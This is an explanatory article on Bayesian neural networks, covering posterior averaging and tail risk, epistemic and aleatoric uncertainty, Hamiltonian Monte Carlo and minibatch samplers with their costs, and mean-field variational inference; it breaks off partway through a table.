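# Bayesian neural networks: why inference is hard to scale, and what posterior averages miss in the tails

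## What a Bayesian neural network computes

A neural network is a mathematical function that uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as an image or a row of measurements, into a prediction. Ordinary training searches for one setting of the weights that fits the example data. A Bayesian neural network instead keeps a probability distribution over weight settings, giving more probability to those that explain the data better. Its prediction is the average of the predictions from all settings, weighted by their probability.

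Bayes' theorem dates from the 1760s. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) traces its use on neural networks to work by David MacKay in 1992 and Radford Neal in 1995. The motive for using it is that training data rarely determine the weights of a large network. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) points out that modern networks typically have many different solutions that fit the data equally well. It argues that the Bayesian approach differs from usual practice in averaging over these solutions instead of picking one.

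### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The calculation starts from a prior and a likelihood. The prior, p(w), is a probability distribution over the weights w that the modeller chooses before looking at the data. For neural networks it is often a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, centred on zero, which favours small weights. The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the outcomes in the training data D. Bayes' rule combines them:

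p(w | D) = p(D | w) × p(w) / p(D)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability distribution over the weights given the training data. The denominator p(D), called the evidence, is the likelihood averaged over every weight setting in proportion to its prior probability. It is the same for all w and only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

Charnock, Perreault-Levasseur and Lanusse (2020), in *Bayesian Neural Networks*, explain the likelihood with ten dice that show nine ones and a six. If the dice are fair, that result has a probability of 0.000017%. If each die lands on one 90% of the time and on six 10% of the time, the probability is between 38% and 39%. If nine of the dice always land on one and the tenth always lands on six, the result is certain. A method that only maximises the likelihood will pick this last explanation, since no probability can be higher than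 one. Most people would hesitate because dice loaded in exactly that pattern are rare, and the prior includes this judgement in the calculation.

Ordinary training minimises the usual error measures, which amounts to maximising the likelihood. Many practitioners also add a penalty on large weights, which has the same effect as a Gaussian prior, and the trained network is then the highest peak of the posterior, as the review *Machine Learning* (2025) notes. Either way, the result is a single set of weights. Such a network can still give a probability, for example a 70% chance that an image shows a cat, but it doesn't show how much other networks that fit the data equally well would have disagreed.

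### The posterior predictive

To predict the outcome y at a new input x, a Bayesian network averages over the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Here p(y | x, w) is the probability that the network with weights w gives to outcome y. The integral averages this probability over all weight settings, in proportion to their posterior density. The result, p(y | x, D), is the posterior predictive.

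Nobody can compute this sum directly for a deep network. A million weights with only two trial values each would give 2 to the power of 1,000,000 settings to evaluate. Gillis and Trappenberg call the posterior intractable for all but the simplest networks. In practice, software draws a limited number of weight settings and averages their predictions. This takes a lot of computation if the draws come from the real posterior, and less if they come from a simpler substitute, such as a Gaussian.

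A small case shows what the average does. Suppose that only three weight settings are possible, A, B and C, and that the prior gives each of them one third. The training data have a probability of 0.0006 under network A, 0.0003 under B and 0.0001 under C. Bayes' rule then gives posterior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a new input, the three networks disagree about the chance of some harmful event:

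| Network | Posterior probability | Probability of harm at the new input | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.060 |
| All | 1.0 | | 0.072 |

The most probable network, A, predicts a 0.01 chance of harm. The median is also 0.01, because A holds more than half of the posterior probability. The posterior predictive is 0.072, about seven times as high, and network C contributes 83% of it. C is in the tail of the distribution over the network's output at this input because it is improbable and its output is extreme.

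The choice between these figures can reverse a decision. If the harm carries a loss of 20 units and a precaution carries a loss of 1, the expected loss without the precaution is 0.2 units at a probability of 0.01 and 1.44 units at 0.072, so only the second figure justifies the precaution. The prior can also change the predictive probability without changing which network is most probable. With a prior of one half on C and one quarter each on A and B, the same data would give C a posterior probability of 0.18 and raise the predictive probability to 0.12, but A would still be the most probable network and would still predict 0.01.

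*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the same situation to a committee whose members hold rival theories, all compatible with the available data, and one unknown member is right. Averaging amounts to a vote, which can go wrong when the correct member is in the minority. The average of 0.072 understates the risk more than eightfold if network C is correct, and overstates it about sevenfold if A is correct. It is the right figure for someone who holds exactly these beliefs and has to act on them, but it is not an upper limit on the risk.

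This kind of disagreement also occurs in actual networks. In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, Fisher and Marzouk (2025) restricted the inner-layer weights to a discrete set of values so that they could write the posterior predictive distribution exactly, as a mixture of Gaussians. In some cases, several weight settings had low training error but produced separate peaks in that distribution.

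### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

The 0.072 in the example combines two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, which more data could reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness in the outcome that would remain even if we knew the right model. Charnock and colleagues would call uncertainty about how the dice are weighted epistemic and the luck of the throw aleatoric.

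*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) illustrates aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with two examples. Measuring a table many times with a ruler gives slightly different readings, and this uncertainty is aleatoric because further readings do not make the ruler less noisy. A classifier trained on 100 pictures of dogs and one of a cat will fail on many cats. More pictures of cats will help, so this uncertainty is epistemic.

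For a numerical outcome, the law of total variance separates the two. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, apply it to Bayesian networks:

Var(y | x) = mean over w of Var(y | x, w) + variance over w of E(y | x, w)

The first term on the right is the variance that each network predicts for the outcome, averaged over the posterior, and it represents aleatoric uncertainty. The second term is the variance of the networks' mean predictions across the posterior, which represents epistemic uncertainty.

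In the three-network example, let y be 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it does not. A network that gives harm the probability p then has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The mean of the variances is 0.0358 and the variance of the means, which is the epistemic part, is 0.0310, so 46% of the total variance of 0.0668 is epistemic. Nearly all of the epistemic part depends on C. If A and B were the only candidates, still weighted two to one, it would fall to about 0.00002. Three networks that all gave harm a probability of 0.072 would produce the same predictive probability and total variance as A, B and C, but none of the variance would be epistemic.

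Depeweg and colleagues give a parallel decomposition for entropy, a measure of unpredictability that suits classification better. In a test that shows why the split is useful, they drew 750 training points, most of them from three clusters, and added noise whose size varied with the input. Their estimate of epistemic uncertainty was highest in the gaps between clusters, where new data would be most informative, while total uncertainty did not pick out those gaps.

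Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, stress that the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty is not absolute, because a change in the model or in the available inputs can turn one into the other. The "aleatoric" term also does not measure noise in the world, and Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, trace much confusion in the field to the assumption that it does. In the example, the true noise variance is 0.0099 if A is correct and 0.24 if C is correct, but the computed aleatoric term is 0.0358.

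Whether "more data could reduce" uncertainty also depends on where the data come from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case with two regions of inputs. All the training data come from the first region, where every label is a fair coin flip. In the second region, every label equals a single hidden bit. Data from the first region contain no information about the bit, so they never shrink the standard epistemic measure for a prediction in the second region, yet one observation there would remove the uncertainty completely. The definition therefore holds only if "more data" includes data from new regions, but much of the field has used the phrase to mean more data like the training set.

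### The exact posterior, the approximation and the data

So far the posterior has been something one can write down. For real networks, "the posterior" can refer to three different objects, and critics and defenders of the method do not always say which one they mean.

The prior, the likelihood and the training data completely determine the exact posterior, p(w | D), whether or not anyone can compute it. The approximate posterior, usually written q(w), is the tractable distribution or finite set of networks that software uses in its place. The data distribution is the unknown process that generates inputs and outcomes.

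The posterior of a Bayesian neural network is a distribution over weights, while the data distribution is over inputs and outcomes, so the two cannot be compared directly. Even unlimited data would not identify one true set of weights, because swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the predictions. Only the posterior predictive, which is a distribution over outcomes, can be compared with the data.

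Predictions can be wrong because the approximate posterior differs from the exact one, or because the exact posterior itself predicts poorly. These two errors can be in opposite directions. For example, if an approximation drops network C and rescales A and B to two thirds and one third, its total variation distance from the exact posterior (the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event) is only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet the predicted probability of harm falls from 0.072 to 0.013. The approximation then predicts better than the exact posterior if harm follows 1% of such inputs, but worse if harm follows 60% of them. A good score on test data is therefore weak evidence that an approximation is close to the exact posterior, and a bad score does not show that the approximation caused the errors.

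The second error usually comes from misspecification, meaning that no weight setting, or none that is plausible under the prior, reproduces the data distribution. For a countable set of theories and independent observations, Bengio and colleagues state that the posterior converges on the true theory as data accumulate, provided that theory is in the set and has some prior probability. If the true theory is missing, the posterior settles on the theories closest to it in relative entropy. The review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) adds that the prior's influence fades as the sample grows in models with a fixed number of parameters, while the effect of a wrong model generally does not.

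### Three claims about Bayesian networks

At a research seminar in Germany in November 2024, the statistician Jeremias Knoblauch said that traditional Bayesian inference assumes a correct model, a prior that captures real beliefs, and a feasible computation. According to the seminar report by Fortuin, Khan and colleagues, *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI*, participants saw significant problems with all three assumptions.

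The most common complaint is that inference does not scale, because computing the posterior, or a faithful approximation to it, takes too much compute for networks of the size people now use. Even advocates largely concede that this is the main obstacle. Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024), who argue for wider use of Bayesian deep learning in *Position*, call scalability the major impediment to it. Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, note that researchers often question even the most common approximations.

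A different claim is that the predictions do not match the data. The strong form of this claim is that even the exact posterior predictive does not match the data. If so, faster computers would not fix the problem.

A mean, mode or variance can hide an improbable network that accounts for most of the risk at a particular input, as C does in the example. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) reports non-Gaussian tails in the predictions of moderately wide networks, so a Gaussian with the right mean and variance can still give the wrong probabilities to extreme outcomes.

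## Drawing samples from the posterior: cost, convergence and recent progress

The complaint that Bayesian inference does not scale begins with the evidence p(D), the denominator of Bayes' rule. Software can compute the prior and the likelihood of any single weight setting with one pass over the training data, but the evidence is an integral over all settings:

p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw

### Why the integral is out of reach

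Estimating the evidence by drawing weight settings at random from the prior and averaging their likelihoods fails because almost no random setting fits the data. Suppose, as a simplification, that a network fits only if each weight lies in the correct half of its prior range. With 10 weights, about one draw in a thousand would fit. With 1,000 weights, about one in 10^301 would, and modern networks have millions of weights or more.

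The settings that do fit are also scattered. The posterior of a deep network has many peaks, called modes, separated by regions of very low probability. Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trace much of this structure to symmetry. The units in a 50-unit hidden layer can be arranged in any of 50! orders without changing the predictions. If the units use the tanh activation function, for which tanh(−a) = −tanh(a), flipping the sign of every weight into and out of a unit also leaves the predictions unchanged, which multiplies the number of equivalent settings by 2^50. One such layer therefore has 50! × 2^50 equivalent settings, or about 3 × 10^79, and a network with three of these layers has about 4 × 10^238.

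Prediction is hard because the posterior has modes that fit the training data about equally well but make different predictions at new inputs. Symmetry alone would not cause this difficulty. The equivalent settings make identical predictions, and under a prior that treats all units alike, such as the usual Gaussian, they also have equal posterior density. A sampler that thoroughly covered one copy of the posterior could therefore give the exact posterior predictive without sampling from the others.

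The modes are more isolated in some layers of a network than in others. When Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues sampled the weights of a seven-layer network, those in the first layer fell into separate clusters, while those in deeper layers spread out and overlapped. The researchers suggest that the deeper layers can do the same job in more ways, and conclude that a sampler may only need to cover the few distinct modes of the early layers.

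### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, step by step

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods sample from the posterior without computing the evidence. They move randomly through the space of weight settings, and each position depends only on the one before. The rules of movement ensure that, in the long run, the share of time the chain spends in any region equals that region's posterior probability. These rules require only the ratio of the posterior densities at two settings, and the evidence cancels in that ratio.

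The standard method for neural networks is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). It treats the weight setting as a particle that slides over a landscape in which probable settings are valleys. Let f(w) = log p(D | w) + log p(w), the logarithm of the posterior density without the evidence. One iteration then goes as follows:

1. Draw a random momentum m, with one Gaussian number for each weight.
2. Change the momentum by half a step in the direction in which f increases: m ← m + (Δ/2)∇f(w), where Δ is the step size and ∇f(w) is the gradient, the vector of slopes of f with respect to each weight.
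3. Move the weights: w ← w + Δm.
4. Change the momentum by another half step, using the gradient at the new position.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, known as leapfrog steps, until the particle has travelled for a set time τ, and call the end point w′ and its momentum m′.
6. Accept w′ as the next sample with probability min(1, exp[f(w′) − f(w) + ½|m|² − ½|m′|²]). Otherwise stay at w and count it again.

The exponent in the last step is the loss of total energy between the start and the end of the path. A real particle without friction would conserve energy, so the exponent would be zero and the chain would accept every proposal. The simulation moves in finite steps, which cause small errors in the energy. If the errors raise the energy by 0.1, the probability of acceptance is 90%, and if they raise it by 3, it is 5%. This accept-or-reject step removes the bias that the finite steps would otherwise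 cause, so the only remaining error comes from stopping the chain after a finite time.

The momentum lets the particle travel far before the accept-or-reject decision, so successive samples can be very different. But every leapfrog step requires computing the gradient over the complete training set.

### The 2021 experiment

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) sampled from the posterior using more computation than anyone had attempted for such networks. They spread the work over 512 TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning, and took up to 100,000 leapfrog steps per sample. They wanted a reference as close to the exact posterior as possible, so that they could study the posterior itself and judge less computationally demanding methods against it. They did not propose their own method for practical use.

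The two main tests used a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a text classifier on IMDB film reviews. Both networks were small by the standards of the time. The researchers removed several common training techniques that do not fit a clean Bayesian calculation. They did not randomly alter the training images, because this makes the likelihood itself random. They also replaced batch normalisation, a type of layer that makes the output for one image depend on the other images processed with it.

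| | CIFAR-10 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Leapfrog steps per sample | 70,248 | 24,836 |
| Chains | 3 | 3 |
| Samples discarded at the start of each chain | 50 | 50 |
| Samples kept per chain | 240 | 400 |
| Time per sample | about 1 hour | 105 seconds |

The number of leapfrog steps is the travel time divided by the step size. Izmailov and colleagues set the travel time to τ = πα/2, where α is the standard deviation of the prior. This is exactly long enough to produce an independent sample from a round Gaussian, and they argued that in large networks the prior mostly determines the width of the posterior. On CIFAR-10, the prior variance was 1/5, so τ ≈ 0.702, and a step size of 0.00001 gave 70,248 steps.

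A larger step size would have required less computation, but in the tests the acceptance probability fell from 72% at a step size of 0.00001 to 22% at 0.0001 and 12.5% at 0.0005.

Each leapfrog step uses the whole training set, so it takes as much computation as one epoch (one pass through the data) of ordinary training. The CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as more than 60 million epochs. Ordinary training of the same network took 500 epochs, and a deep ensemble of 50 networks took 25,000.

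### Did the chains converge?

HMC is only exact in the limit of infinite running time, so the value of this reference depends on whether three chains of 240 samples were long enough. The usual check is a statistic called R-hat, which compares chains that started from different points. One can compute it for any number that varies along the chain, such as a single weight or the predicted probability that a certain test image shows a cat. With M chains of N samples each, let W be the average variance within a chain and V the variance of the M chain averages. Then:

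R-hat = ((M + 1)/M) × (((N − 1)/N) × W + V)/W − (N − 1)/(MN)

If all chains sample from the same distribution, R-hat is close to 1. Suppose that three chains of 240 samples give average probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for "cat", with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each chain. R-hat is then about 13, far above the benchmark of 1.1 that Izmailov and colleagues used. For three chains of this length, an R-hat of 1.1 means that the standard deviation of the chain averages is about 28% of the standard deviation within a chain.

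R-hat was below 1.1 for 91% of the network's predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. It was also small for most of the weights but very large for some, and Izmailov and colleagues acknowledged that the chains were sampling from different distributions over the weights.

Other checks gave similar results. For the same computation, predictions from two or three chains were only slightly better than those from a single chain. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose slowly as the researchers discarded more early samples, and levelled off once they had discarded about 50. They concluded that a single chain can travel through connected regions of the posterior that contain networks with quite different predictions. They conceded that no such check is conclusive, because a region the chains never found could hold most of the posterior probability.

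R-hat can also fail to detect errors in the tails. It compares averages and variances, so chains can pass the check at an input even if they have all missed the same small group of networks with extreme outputs there.

### Bushnaq's objection

About four years later, Lucius Bushnaq argued in the blog post *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training* that the chains had not covered the posterior properly. According to the post, the networks sampled by HMC generalised worse than networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method. This surprised Bushnaq, who holds that exact Bayesian updating is the best possible way to learn from data and that SGD should therefore at best match it.

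Bushnaq therefore blames the sampler. Simple solutions, which generalise well, occupy far more of the weight space than complex ones, so a correct chain should spend most of its time in their large basins. Bushnaq suspects that the chains jumped between basins so rapidly that they oversampled the small ones, and cites the poor R-hat values in weight space as evidence. On this view, good agreement in function space is not enough to show that the sampling is correct, because the posterior is a distribution over weights.

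However, fast movement does not bias a valid sampler. Rensmeyer and Niggemann (2024), in *On the Convergence of Locally Adaptive and Scalable Diffusion-Based Sampling Methods*, state that for a closely related family of samplers, the probability of a region equals the long-run fraction of time the process spends there. Suppose a large basin has 90% of the posterior probability and a small one has 10%. One chain might leave the large basin on 1% of the steps it takes there and the small basin on 9% of the steps it takes there. Another might leave them on 10% and 90% of those steps, respectively. The second chain jumps between basins ten times as often, but both chains spend 90% of their time in the large basin in the long run. After a short run, the faster chain gives the better estimate because it has visited each basin more often.

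A sampler can spend too little time in large basins if its rules are wrong. Rensmeyer and Niggemann give the example of a method that doubles its step size in one region without correcting for it, and so spends only about half as much time there as it should. The HMC algorithm of Izmailov and colleagues used a fixed step size and an accept-or-reject step, which together rule this out. (The rule printed in their appendix has a ratio of log-densities where a ratio of densities belongs, apparently a misprint.)

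A more realistic danger is that chains move too slowly. If a chain never leaves the basin where it started, the number of samples from each basin depends on the starting points rather than the posterior. Large R-hat values in weight space are a sign that chains move too little between regions, which is the opposite of what Bushnaq proposes.

Even that sign is ambiguous for neural networks, because two chains in mirror-image copies of the same mode would have very different weights but identical predictions. Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues therefore argue that the classical R-hat, which assumes that each weight has a fixed meaning, is not a useful check in weight space. For prediction, it is enough that the chains sample the right distribution over functions.

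The premise about generalisation is also mostly wrong. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, HMC reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for the deep ensemble and 83.4% for a single network trained by SGD. It also gave higher probabilities to the correct answers. HMC lost its advantage only on artificially corrupted images, which come from a different distribution than the training data. So the main result Bushnaq tried to explain away does not exist, and the result on corrupted images needs a separate explanation.

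Part of the objection still holds, because agreement between chains does not prove that they covered the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues make the same point. Their samples are the best available reference for networks of this kind, but nobody has shown that they are exact.

### Sampling with small batches

Ordinary training is fast because each step uses a small batch of examples instead of the whole data set. Stochastic-gradient sampling takes over this shortcut. Its simplest form, stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, goes back to work by Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh in 2011, and Gillis and Trappenberg describe it as SGD with a calibrated amount of added noise. Each step has the form

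w ← w + (ε/2) × g(w) + noise of variance ε

where ε is the step size and g(w) is an estimate of the gradient ∇f(w) from one batch. Without the noise, the weights would settle at a peak of the posterior. The noise keeps them moving around it, by the right amount if g(w) is exact and ε is tiny.

Izmailov and colleagues trained on 40,960 images and used batches of 80 for their less demanding methods, so one leapfrog step of HMC took as much computation as 512 small-batch steps. Their five Langevin chains ran for 50,000 epochs in total, using less than a thousandth of the computation HMC required.

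With minibatches, the chain no longer samples exactly from the posterior, for two reasons. It skips the accept-or-reject step, which would need the full data set, and the random choice of batches adds noise to the gradient. Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*, reduced the second problem by going through all the batches once and then again in reverse, so that much of the error cancels. For accurate samplers of this type, this makes the bias proportional to the square of the step size, rather than to the step size itself as with random batches, so halving the step size cuts the bias to a quarter instead of a half. The proof assumes a posterior with a single smooth peak, which deep networks do not have.

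Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, instead use the mini-batch gradient noise as the source of randomness. Their sampler moves a particle at constant total energy and lets the noisy gradients scatter its direction. They prove that this works in idealised continuous time if the noise is equally strong in all directions, but mini-batch noise usually varies in strength with direction.

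A test on a ten-dimensional Gaussian measured bias as the squared error in the average of w², divided by the variance of w². The bias was 0.003 when the noise was equal across directions and 0.502 when it was uneven and correlated. Rescaling each weight by a running estimate of its noise reduced the second figure to 0.055, still far above the 0.0001 for the version that uses all the data.

They also replaced the accept-or-reject step with a safeguard that takes little compute: it undoes any step whose energy error is above roughly the 98th percentile of recent errors. This keeps the chain from drifting into regions of very low probability, and without it the sampler failed badly on large networks. The safeguard does not restore exactness, and Sommer, Diao and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains.

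One kind of bias remains however small the steps are. Several popular samplers adapt the step size of each weight, as modern training methods do, but omit a correction term that would roughly double the computation per step. Their inventors claimed that the omission hardly matters. Rensmeyer and Niggemann showed for one-dimensional cases that such a method samples from the posterior divided by the local step-size factor, even with the full data set and vanishing steps. Because the steps grow where the gradient is small, the method spends too little time near the peaks. Sommer, Diao and colleagues omit a similar correction from their rescaling to save computation.

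### Starting chains from trained networks

A chain that starts from a random setting may need a very long time to find any network that fits the data. Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues measured how often chains fail in this way on small regression problems. HMC with fixed settings beat a linear model in only 1% of their experiments. A self-tuning version of HMC did much better with tanh units, but many chains never left their starting area with the widely used ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input.

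Their remedy is to train several networks in the ordinary way and start one chain from each, which leaves the prior and the likelihood unchanged. The chains needed a warm-up of 100 steps instead of 10,000, and with 1,000 samples per chain the average prediction error was lower than the linear model's on all six data sets. On a data set of noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, the average log probability of the correct outcomes was 0.58 with 1,000 samples, compared with 0.19 for the deep ensemble. (These are log densities for a continuous outcome, so they can be positive.) On a data set about concrete, however, the average prediction error with 100 samples was more than twice the deep ensemble's and higher even than the linear model's. It varied widely between repetitions, and with 1,000 samples it was about the same as the ensemble's.

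Starting chains from trained networks solves the problem of finding good regions, but it can distort the weight each region gets. Suppose one region holds 90% of the posterior probability and another holds 10%, and training ends up in each equally often. If the chains never cross between regions, half of the merged samples will come from each. The samples then describe the posterior well around each trained network, but the training method determines the weight of each region.

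Paulin and colleagues explicitly restrict sampling to local regions. They modify the posterior by penalizing distance from the trained network, which creates a single well-behaved peak, and confine the chain to a box around it. Four chains in the same box agreed well after 10 epochs. This is evidence of convergence only to the local distribution, which they note can still be far from the full posterior. Running chains from several trained networks brings the result closer. On images of clothing, faces and chest X-rays, these groups of chains were slightly more accurate than ordinary ensembles with the same number of networks, and their predicted probabilities matched the observed frequencies considerably better.

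Other methods are further from strict sampling. *Walking on the Fiber* (Reichlin, Vasco and Kragic, 2025) repeatedly pushes copies of a trained network in random directions and lets each recover with a few steps of ordinary training. A second network then learns to generate new weight settings along these paths. The method gives each path equal probability, and no step makes the time spent in a region match its posterior probability. It therefore finds nearby networks that fit the data but doesn't estimate how probable each one is.

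### Has sampling caught up with training?

Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, argue that these advances have made the common view of sampling as hopelessly slow outdated. They write that sampling took 10 or 100 times as long as training with older methods and software, but that a chain with a good starting point now takes about as long as the training that produced that starting point. In one small example, a single chain of 1,000 samples matched a deep ensemble of 35 networks and took less time to compute.

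To show that the approach works for larger networks, they collected results from three earlier papers:

| Network and task | Weights sampled | Measure | Baseline | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Log probability of correct answer (higher is better) | −0.30 (deep ensemble) | −0.26 |
| | | Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | Log probability of correct answer | −0.99 (deep ensemble) | −0.77 |
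| | | Accuracy | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 0.56 (weight averaging) | 0.31 |
| | | Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3, detecting unfamiliar text | 218 million of 8 billion | Detection score (higher is better) | 0.80 (ordinary training) | 0.95 |
| | | Loss on English text (lower is better) | 4.20 | 4.40 |

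Sampling does better in six of the eight comparisons. It ties on accuracy for the vision transformer and does worse on English text for Llama 3, a language model from Meta. It mostly improves the quality of the predicted probabilities and hardly changes accuracy. On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, the difference in log probability corresponds to a rise in the typical probability given to the correct class from about 37% to 46%.

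The choice of baselines somewhat favors sampling. Weight averaging and ordinary training each produce a single network, so part of sampling's gain in the last two experiments may come from averaging several networks. The table also shows only the newest sampler for the first two networks. In the full results of Sommer, Diao and colleagues, a sampler from 2020 did slightly better than the newest one on CIFAR-10 in both log probability and accuracy. On Imagenette, the two older samplers were less accurate than the deep ensemble. The evidence therefore supports well-tuned samplers more than sampling in general.

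The Llama 3 result comes from *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (Duffield, Donatella and colleagues, 2024). They froze all of the model except the last attention layer and ran ten parallel versions of that layer, which took about 16 hours on one high-end graphics processor. When they used a single long chain instead, it explored little of the layer's posterior, and its samples were so similar that the model appeared to have little epistemic uncertainty. The resulting measure of epistemic uncertainty worked worse than one that did not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

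*Investigating Batch Inference in a Sequential Monte Carlo Framework for Neural Networks* (2026) still describes MCMC as scaling poorly to high-dimensional models. It explores an alternative that updates many weight settings in parallel, using a gradually larger share of the data, but notes that methods of this family can also require too much computation to be practical for large networks.

The two positions are partly about different kinds of sampling. Exact sampling of the whole posterior with the full data set is still infeasible for large networks, but approximate sampling with small batches around a handful of trained networks has become feasible. Sommer and Rügamer accept that this is approximate and defend it as better than the alternatives. In their view, leaving out the accept-or-reject step usually causes less error than poor starting points and too few samples, and a strict correction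 would reject nearly every proposal in a large network. This defence covers the error from finite step sizes, but not the bias that Rensmeyer and Niggemann found, which remains as the step size approaches zero.

### The costs of sampling, storing, predicting and verifying

The claim that sampling takes about as much compute as training refers only to generating the samples, and it applies to each chain. Paulin and colleagues trained each network for 20 epochs and then sampled around it for 40, so each chain took three times as much compute as training one network. Ten chains would take thirty times as much.

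Finding good settings can require further computation. Sommer, Diao and colleagues varied the starting step size over four orders of magnitude on a small language model. Their sampler improved on the deep ensemble at every value tested, while an established sampler failed badly at some. Sommer and Rügamer write that small-batch samplers are highly sensitive to such settings.

Each sample is also a copy of all the sampled weights. At four bytes per weight, 1,000 samples of the 11.2-million-weight network take up about 45 gigabytes, and 1,000 samples of the Llama 3 layer would take up about 870 gigabytes. Sommer and Rügamer consider disk space cheap and recommend keeping nearly every sample, because different uses need different samples. They say that estimating the probability of rare events takes more samples than estimating an average. They expect that only the organisations able to train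 the very largest models could store many copies of them.

In everyday use, prediction is a larger obstacle than sampling, because sampling is done once but every new input has to pass through every stored network. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that a prediction can take up to 1,000 times as long as with a single network, even when ten processor cores share the work. They call for methods that compress a large set of samples into a small one with similar predictions. Compression adds another approximation, though, and a method that preserves the average prediction could easily discard the few networks that predict something different.

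Faster hardware helps least with verifying convergence. Sommer and Rügamer concede that "no one can guarantee convergence in practice" for high-dimensional networks with a realistic budget. They consider the standard diagnostics unreliable because symmetry makes those for weights uninformative, and those for predictions can favor similar chains when the chains should be exploring different modes.

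Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues propose checking each chain separately by cutting it into four parts and comparing them layer by layer. This can show that a chain has stabilised, but it can't reveal a region that no chain has visited. *From Global to Local* (2025) tests samplers on deep linear networks, which are easier to analyse mathematically, and on a four-layer transformer, but only near a trained network. A more direct test is to compare a faster sampler's predictions with those of a long HMC run on the full data set, which is practical only for small networks.

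## Replacing the posterior with something easier to fit

Most Bayesian methods for deep networks choose a simple distribution q(w) and fit it to the posterior instead of running a long chain. The obvious candidate is a Gaussian, defined by a mean for each weight and a covariance matrix, a table of how much each weight varies and how each pair varies together.

### Memory and the independence assumption

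The ResNet-18 image classifier from the sampling comparisons has 11.2 million weights, so one trained copy takes 45 megabytes at four bytes per number. A full covariance matrix needs an entry for every pair of weights. Storing each pair only once still takes about 6 × 10^13 numbers, or some 250 terabytes. Inverting the matrix, as some methods require, takes on the order of 10^21 operations. A network with ten times as many weights would need a hundred times the memory and a thousand times the operations.

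If q treats the weights as independent, the covariance between any two different weights is zero. q then needs only a mean and a variance for each weight, which is 22.4 million numbers, or 90 megabytes.

Treating the weights as independent saves memory, but they are usually dependent under the posterior. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the data show only that the product is close to 1. A larger w₁ then goes with a smaller w₂ under the posterior. If q treats the two weights as independent, it has to either give probability to pairs with the wrong product or make both weights nearly certain.

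One compromise, from *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), is to write each layer's weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices and give those an approximate posterior, so weights that share a factor vary together. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, thin matrices of width 10 need 40,000 means and variances instead of 2 million, but the layer can then only use weight matrices of rank 10 or less.

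### Mean-field variational inference

Variational inference approximates the posterior p(w | D) over the weights w, given data D, by optimising a simpler distribution q(w). The mean-field version treats the weights as independent under q, usually giving each one a Gaussian with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. Training adjusts q to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q to the posterior, which is the average of log q(w) − log p(w | D) over draws from q. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

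The posterior contains the evidence p(D), which nobody can compute, but the evidence separates out:

log p(D) = ELBO + KL(q(w) ‖ p(w | D))

ELBO = E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

ELBO stands for evidence lower bound. A KL divergence is never negative, so the ELBO can't exceed log p(D). Since log p(D) does not depend on q, any change to q that raises the ELBO reduces the KL divergence between q and the posterior by the same amount.

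The first term of the ELBO is the average log-likelihood of the training data over draws from q, which is higher when the network fits the data better. The second term subtracts the divergence of q from the prior. With a standard Gaussian prior, halving a weight's σ from 0.1 to 0.05 increases this divergence by about 0.69, so the optimiser will make this change only if the average log-likelihood rises by more than that.

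The earlier example of three networks, with likelihoods of 0.0006, 0.0003 and 0.0001 and equal prior probabilities, shows how the terms trade off:

| q for networks A, B, C | Average log-likelihood | Divergence from prior | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
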